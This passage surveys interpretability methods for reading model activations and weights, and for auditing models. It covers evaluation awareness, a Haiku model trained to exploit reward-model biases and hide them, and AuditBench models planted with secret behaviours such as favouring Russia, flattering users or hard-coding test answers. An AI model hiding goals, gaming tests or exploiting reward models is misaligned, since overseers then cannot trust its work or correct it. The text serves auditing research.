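A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions said it would be rewarded for even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, though the edit didn't name any number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the original behavior was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers ran the same test through Anthropic's public service.

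### Russian replies and unspoken suspicions

A description can be useful even if some details are wrong, as long as it suggests something researchers can check another way. Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The same pattern appeared in four other conversations, each with a different language. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They found such examples in the training data.

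They had no such records to check when they studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

A response counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes the measure very sensitive to mistakes. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses would count as aware. To see how often this happened, the researchers applied the measure to 50 ordinary coding conversations. It flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

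They also rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case. This would be expected if the model had become less suspicious, but also if the verbaliser were recovering the prompt and judging for itself whether it looked like a test. Steering is stronger evidence because it left the prompts unchanged. Subtracting a direction for being tested from the activations lowered the measured awareness, and adding the direction raised it. So the measure depends on the model's state as well as the prompt. However, a score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

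### An audit without the training data

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training included documents about a made-up study of biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to discover that the model knew its odd habits would exploit errors in the reward models' scoring.

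Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which other tools hadn't reliably achieved. A typical agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response, and found autoencoder descriptions that connected the chocolate to known biases in reward models. The autoencoder helped agents see what the odd habits had in common, but it didn't help them find more of those habits.

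The verbaliser had started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its own weights contained the made-up study. It could have mentioned the biases from memory even if they weren't in the activation. But the activations seem to have mattered too, because an autoencoder for a later layer, which also started as a copy of the model, mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The method generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Describing the activation at every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

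### Better training for oracles

Bauer and colleagues addressed text inversion by changing the questions that oracles train on. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written-out reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but possibly answerable using the activations from that part. An oracle trained on such questions gains less from reconstructing the text.

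They also released AObench, a set of tests for oracles on which a score of 0 means no better than chance. The new questions alone raised the score for an oracle on Qwen3 8B from 0.244 to 0.310. The score reached 0.435 when they also used activations from five neighbouring layers, trained on text that the target model had written, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

The oracle's answers also became more specific. At first this led to more invented details, because a specific answer gives an oracle more chances to be wrong. The later changes raised its score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%.

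Some of the earlier poor results came from how researchers had tested oracles. On a yes-or-no task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "no". But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct (AUROC 0.83). The number of activations also matters. When asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50 tokens' activations, which was higher than Qwen3 8B scored when reading the full text.

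### When to believe an oracle

An oracle's answer doesn't reliably show how certain it is. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ways of estimating that certainty on the secret-word task. They asked four oracles to state their confidence from 0 to 100. They also asked each question 20 times and measured how often the most common answer came up. In a third method, they gave the oracles a list of 20 candidate words and took the one with the highest probability.

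| Oracle | Correct in its own words | Correct when choosing from the list | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The oracles' stated confidence did not help in judging whether an answer was correct. The Gemma 2 oracle gave "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was a much better guide.

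The list helped because most wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password" rather than other secret words, and these took probability away from the right word. An oracle can therefore have information that doesn't appear in its written answer. But an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such list and has to rely on something like agreement.

Relying on agreement discards many correct answers. On the same kind of task, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, that would leave about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 correct and 534 wrong without the filter.

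Agreement can't reveal a blind spot that affects every answer in the same way. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from a model with a secret word made it worse at finding that word, though they had expected it to become especially good at this. For models trained only on the hinting game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. The 94% and 71% are well above what the oracles of Torrielli and colleagues scored when answering in their own words, probably because the activations came from the models' responses, which often contained hints.

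A linear probe could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle's later layers ranked other words above it. Undoing the effect of the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 brought back much of the word's probability.

A likely reason is that the secret left a trace in the activations throughout training, but the training answers were about other things, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. Natural language autoencoders could have a similar weakness, because a reconstructor can learn to add anything that is the same in every activation, and the verbaliser mentioning it would then not improve the reconstruction. This matters for auditing because an auditor may be looking for a constant tendency. The experiment covered five words and one type of model, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are.

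### Reading a network's weights as text

A verbaliser needs special training and receives activations as vectors. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT instead used GPT-6 Astra, an ordinary chatbot model from OpenAI. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked the model what the networks did. Weights differ from activations, but they look just as meaningless to a person.

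According to Kundu's summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra named the game that each of four networks had learned to play. It recognised whether each of three image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, but mistook the filled shapes for outlines. From the middle layers of three small language models, it worked out whether each had trained on English, Python code or Japanese in Latin letters, and it correctly identified the attention heads that copy earlier text. For the language models, it could run Python code to analyse the weights.

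Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two versions of a 270-million-parameter Gemma model was sycophantic. It succeeded for all three pairs once it could see where the models' attention went on prompts it had written. Astra also raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights. As Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* points out, the edit mainly removed a fault that made the model repeat itself, and didn't teach it new mathematics.

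Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026). Astra was right in 12 of 12 attempts and did no better than guessing when the researchers shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights. They found that most of the information was in the first layer. Each input to these networks stands for one kind of object at one place on the board. During training, a weight changes only if its input is sometimes active, so the first layer ends up with a rough map of where each object appears. A person can see the same map by coloring the weights by size. On three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what.

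When the weights don't make the answer obvious, models tend to give a familiar one. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus described it as a classifier of animal photographs from CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small pictures. In another test, Ahmed took a real CIFAR-10 network and changed the order of its outputs. Opus still found which outputs belonged together, but misnamed them, as if they were in the usual order. Kundu saw something similar with three of his own language models. Opus answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although only one of the models had trained on English.

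Some failures depend on which model does the reading. In Kundu's tests, Opus identified the sycophantic Gemma model from its weights in all six attempts, which would happen by luck about 1.6% of the time, though it also had the model's vocabulary and token table. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra could usually identify a language model that someone had poisoned with hidden malicious behavior, but it never worked out what the behavior was or what triggered it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks the skill probably comes from training on people's earlier experiments.

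The clearest case of numbers that language models can read but people can't is a network that Astra itself wrote to play the game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights weren't zero, and they worked as on-off switches. Astra and Opus each translated the network into a short Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that Goworek and colleagues tested. A network trained on such a game in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, mostly with small values, and nobody has translated one into a program like this. Larger networks are also harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, without tools, reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse with 3,457. Printing the weights of Llama 3.3 70B would take about 180 billion tokens, even in Kundu's most compact format.

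## How does one get from readings to what the network computes?

Even a correct reading of every layer would leave the steps between layers unknown. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the readings might be "Dallas" in the early layers, "Texas" in the middle ones and "Austin" at the end. The model would produce these readings if it worked out the state and then looked up its capital. But it would also produce them if it had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, and "Texas" was a by-product that no later layer used.

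The weights determine how each layer's activations follow from those of the layer before, but Llama 3.3 70B does tens of billions of multiplications per token, and nobody could learn much from a list of them. Researchers instead look for a short description of the computation, such as "find the state, then its capital", and test it by changing activations. If the answer depends on the Texas step, replacing the activations that represent Texas with those for California should change "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model memorised the answer, the replacement should make no difference.

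### Patching and its score

Patching combines activations from two runs of the same model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activation of one part, such as an attention head or an MLP block.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which has a different answer.
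3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but put the saved activation in place of that part's own.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

A common measure of the answer is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The patching score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

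Suppose the measure is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 2.6 after the patch. The patching score is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8, so patching this one part restores 80% of the difference. The scores of different parts needn't add up to 1. If an MLP block retrieves "Paris" and an attention head then copies it to the last token, patching either one could give a score close to 1.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, so a part that only recognises landmarks has much the same activation in both runs, and patching it has little effect. To find that part, a researcher would need a corrupted prompt about something that isn't a landmark.

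In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) applied the method to GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The correct next word is the name that occurs only once. Patching the output of a single attention head, head 9 in layer 9, gave a score of 1.02, slightly more than the whole gap. Patching head 7 in layer 10 moved the answer the wrong way, giving a strongly negative score.

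These results match a circuit that other researchers had worked out in 2022. A circuit is a set of parts, and the links between them, that together carry out a task. In this one, some heads suppress the name that occurs twice, and later heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The patching scores alone show where information about the right name passes through the network, but not what each head does with it.

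### What ablation and steering can prove

A part can matter even if removing it changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in the field, gives a small example. The input is 0 or 1, and two units, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves every output correct, because the other still carries the input. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither does anything. Only ablating both together shows that they matter, and a real network has too many combinations of units to try them all.

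Patching works better here because it shows that A can affect the answer. When the input is 0, giving A the value it has when the input is 1 changes the output to 1.

Language models have backup paths too, and some become active only after an ablation, when later parts take over the job of the missing one. This is called the hydra effect. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 and picked out fifteen dictionary units that responded to particular names. The right name led the wrong one by 3.73 on average, and ablating one of these units lowered the lead by about 0.7. But the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts after he ablated all fifteen together. Backup paths may explain this, but the fifteen units accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the rest could also have carried the names. The most selective units also tended to have the least effect on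 the answer, so choosing units by how clear their labels look can be misleading.

Ablation can also hurt the network's performance for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11. Setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never received in training, and the resulting errors may reveal little about what the neuron does. Arora and colleagues mostly use mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. This works for the neuron in the example, but not for one that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, since its average of 5 never occurs. Patching uses a value that occurs on a real input, but the combination of that value with the network's other activations may still be new.

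Steering can show that adding a direction changes the output, but not that the model uses the direction that way on its own. For example, adding enough of the word vector for "Paris" to the last layer would make GPT-2 answer "Paris" to any question. A failed attempt also proves little, because the researcher may have added too little of the direction or chosen the wrong layer. Steering is more convincing when the researcher predicts both a particular new answer and what should stay the same.

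### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the Dallas prompt. It uses an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which units are active on one prompt and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others.

The units in the graph come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network with 30 million units that Lindsey and colleagues trained to replace the model's MLP blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLP blocks will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding the activation it receives. The prediction is never perfect, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which make the totals exact but which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which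 tokens it reads from, and hold them fixed, so the graph can't explain why the model attended to a particular word.

With attention fixed, the strength of a link is easy to calculate. If a "Dallas" unit has an activation of 3, and each point of activation adds 0.5 to a "Texas" unit's total, the link has a strength of 1.5. The researchers delete weak links and units, then group the remaining units by meaning.

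In the graph for the Dallas prompt, units for "Dallas" activated units for "Texas", and units for "capital" activated units that make the model say a capital. Both paths led to units for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" units also linked directly to the "Austin" units. So Haiku seems to have used both of the computations we started with, the one that goes through Texas and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

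The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of units at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the units for saying a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the units for saying a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. When they took the units for California from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and inhibited those for Texas, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

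Some of these tests are stricter than others. The method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effect on units before that layer automatically agrees with the graph. Effects on the model's answer are not guaranteed to agree, so Lindsey and colleagues give them the most weight. The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence both for this reason and because the researchers labelled and grouped the units before they saw the results.

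The result of a swap also depends on where it is made. *MicroLens* (2026) repeats the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 4B with the Jacobian lens. Swapping Texas for California at the word "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento", but the same swap at another place made it name a state instead of a capital. A researcher who tried only the second place might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use Texas as an intermediate step.

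### When a weak link looks like the main one

An intervention can also make a minor path look like the main one. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that, like the one the AI agents audited, was trained to exploit reward models' supposed bias toward chocolate in recipes. When they asked it for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing its units for reward-model biases changed the answer to "vegetables", which suggests that the model chose chocolate to exploit the bias.

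According to the graph, however, those units pushed only weakly towards "chocolate". Units that are active in all kinds of recipes, such as units for herbs, pushed more strongly. Training had apparently made the model favor chocolate in recipes generally, in addition to creating the deliberate-looking route through the biases. When several paths together are just strong enough to produce an answer, removing even a weak one can change the answer.

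Lindsey and colleagues say that graphs like these gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones capture only a small part of what the model does. A later paper, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), tested 100 questions like the one about Dallas. All had the same two-step form, so there was a known middle step to look for. The paper's software grouped the units automatically and found that step in 97 of the questions. Suppressing the step made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made that answer more likely. This success rate is much higher, but the earlier figure covers prompts for which nobody knew in advance what the graph should contain.

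### Tracing the same steps through ordinary neurons

Most researchers had built such graphs from learned units because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. Arora and colleagues found that much of this size difference arose because earlier comparisons used the numbers that an MLP block writes to the residual stream, which have no privileged axes. Using the activations of the neurons inside the block instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

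Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better way of estimating how much each neuron contributes. Their method treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multiplications. Suppose a neuron's total is 2, with 1.5 coming from one earlier neuron and 0.5 from another. The Swish curve multiplies 2 by about 0.88, which gives 1.76. Holding that factor at 0.88 credits the two earlier neurons with 1.32 and 0.44. These credits are approximate because removing the second neuron would also shrink the factor, so the result would fall by more than 0.5, not by 0.44. The researchers therefore use the estimates to choose neurons, but test the chosen circuit in the original model.

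The test has two parts, and both formulas resemble the patching score:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

completeness = (all but the circuit − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. If the values are 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.8 for the circuit alone and 1.2 for the model without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. Completeness helps detect backup paths. In the tiny network with units A and B, a circuit consisting of A alone has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because B can do the task when A is ablated.

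One task was to choose between verb forms such as "does" and "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each token. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features had to be of similar size.

Arora and colleagues then gave the Dallas question to the version of this model trained for conversation. They found 257 neurons with a large influence, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states, as in Haiku. On most of 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of the capital.

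Two different models, examined with two kinds of unit, therefore both seem to use Texas as an intermediate step. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues chose their 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by Arora's team, groups the neurons automatically. The complete graph for the Dallas question also contained many groups related to other states, but most of these groups had little effect on the answer. Steering one labelled "western state capitals" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5%. Steering another, labelled as the first token of a capital city, made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93.4%.

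### A patch that creates the step it seems to find

The experiments so far change whole parts or groups of units. Researchers often want to patch a single direction instead, since features need not line up with neurons. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the predicted answer even when the model doesn't use that direction.

Suppose a block's activation is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. No later layer uses the first number. Later layers do use the second, and a positive value makes them favor "Paris", but it is 0 for both landmarks. The block therefore has no influence on the choice on these prompts, and the model gets its answer from elsewhere.

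Now patch along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two numbers:

patched activation = Colosseum activation + (p_Eiffel − p_Colosseum) × v

Here p is the dot product of an activation with v, which is 0.71 for the Eiffel Tower and −0.71 for the Colosseum. The difference is 1.41, and 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) is (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 1). The second number is now positive, and the model moves towards "Paris". The patch used a difference that the model ignores to switch on a number that was inactive, so it would be wrong to conclude from this result that the block stores the landmark's city along v.

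This illusion is easy to produce by accident, because an MLP block has many directions that don't affect later layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, each block has 20,480 more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so at least that many independent directions have no effect on the stream. Researchers often search automatically for a direction that has the desired effect when patched, and an illusory direction can score as well as a real one. In the task with two names, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP block that seemed to store the position of the names, although the block contributes almost nothing to the task.

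A simple check would have exposed the false finding in the example. Replacing the Colosseum's whole activation with the Eiffel Tower's gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer. A direction is suspect if patching it has more effect than patching the whole activation. Removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read leaves (0, 0.71), and patching along that has no effect either. The check isn't decisive, because a block could really contain two directions whose effects cancel out. But Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts would contain such a pair.

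They also used the same kind of search to find a direction in the residual stream that does represent the position of the names, and confirmed it with further experiments. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. The California swap in Haiku is also less prone to it, because the units came from the prompt about Oakland and not from a search for units that would make the model say "Sacramento".

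### When every algorithm fits

A more ambitious approach, called causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a complete algorithm. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing a step in one has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the other.

The algorithm for the Dallas question has a variable for the state. Replacing that variable's value with the one from the Oakland question makes the algorithm output "Sacramento". To make the same swap in the network, a researcher needs an alignment map, which converts an activation into new coordinates, including some that stand for the state. The researcher converts the activations from both prompts, replaces the Dallas prompt's state coordinates with the Oakland prompt's, converts the result back into an activation and runs the remaining layers. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such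 swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

In most of this work the map is linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak conditions. Two of these conditions are that different inputs give different activations and that every possible output results from some activation.

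Roughly, a flexible enough map can do the computation itself. The activation differs for each input, so the map can act as a lookup table that identifies the prompt, determines that Oakland is in California, and picks an activation that happens to make the network output "Sacramento". This can work even if the network doesn't represent the state. Similarly, a large probe can learn a task from its labels.

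Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models that had random weights. On the task with two names, their maps reached 100% accuracy. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia model, which can't do the task.

The test becomes meaningful again once the researcher limits the map in advance. A linear map can't act as a general lookup table, so a high score with one is better evidence about the network. But the limit is an assumption about how the network stores information, and a linear map will miss anything stored in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, but it helps to report how complicated the map had to be. In their experiments, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so the map's simplicity reflects something the models had learned, even where its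 accuracy doesn't.

### The dead salmon and its neural counterpart

A method that finds an algorithm in a random network has produced a false positive. Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported a famous false positive from neuroscience in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling.

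They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest at 8,064 points in the scan, using a threshold that a point should pass by chance once in a thousand tests. At that threshold, one would expect about eight false positives. They found 16 active points, some of them clustered inside the salmon's brain cavity. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active points remained, even with much looser thresholds. All the main software packages already offered this correction, but in the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted 67 of 260 papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 that hadn't used it.

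*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar control for neural networks. The researcher makes several copies of the network with random weights, applies the same method to each, and counts how many copies do at least as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If three of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained network.

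The paper applies this to probes on BERT. A probe for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones in any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it survives passing through even random layers, as Voita and Titov found with ELMo. The control shows how much the training added, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

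Another experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia 160M and randomised only the layers above them. A probe for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The probe did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the model builds up its information about geography, but most of what the probe reads was already in the word vectors.

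Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because the test can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. In the network with units A and B, "the answer comes from A" and "the answer comes from B" fit the ordinary outputs equally well, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits until an experiment rules some of them out. Setting each unit to 1 when the input is 0 is such an experiment, and it shows that both units matter.

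### Problems with a known answer

Random networks can expose a method's false positives, but they can't show whether the method would find a mechanism that exists. To test that, researchers need a network they already understand, just as Jonas and Kording used a microprocessor whose workings were already known.

One way to get a network whose computation is already known is to write a program and compile it into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts how often a letter has occurred, its author knows which attention head collects the letters and where the network stores the count, and can check whether patching finds them. The network that GPT-6 Astra wrote to play Breakout is a similar case. Compiled networks are good for catching mistakes in a method, but success on them is weaker evidence that the method works on trained networks. The parts of a compiled network usually have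 one job each, whereas training can spread a job over many parts and create backup paths.

Another way is to plant a behavior in an ordinary model and see whether an investigator can find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or secretly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

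The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation and generated text-completion prompts | 58.0% |
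| Conversation and generated prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation and generated openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent sees how the target responds. None of the three uses activations. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

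Tools that use activations helped only with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method of preventing confessions. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone. Activation oracles and one form of steering did best, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

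The tools for reading activations were applied to 50 general prompts, but some of the behaviors appear only in special circumstances, so this result doesn't settle what the activations contain. For example, one kind of model gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the tools that use activations helped to find this. On the other hand, planted behaviors, such as the hidden aim that the Jacobian lens revealed, may leave clearer traces than behaviors that arise in ordinary training.

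AuditBench didn't test single neurons as a tool. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, but their results are only a rough guide to how well neurons would work in an audit. Detecting a known kind of text is easier than auditing, where the investigator first has to think of the behavior to look for.

The agent often failed at the step from evidence to hypothesis. One group of models cheated at programming problems they couldn't solve by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed a relevant active unit, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. It made better use of the same tool with models that were skeptical of AI regulation. Units about AI governance led it to ask about particular laws, and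 its success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. An activation oracle raised it to 14, and two of the tools that only generate prompts raised it to 15. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger investigator might get more out of the same readings.
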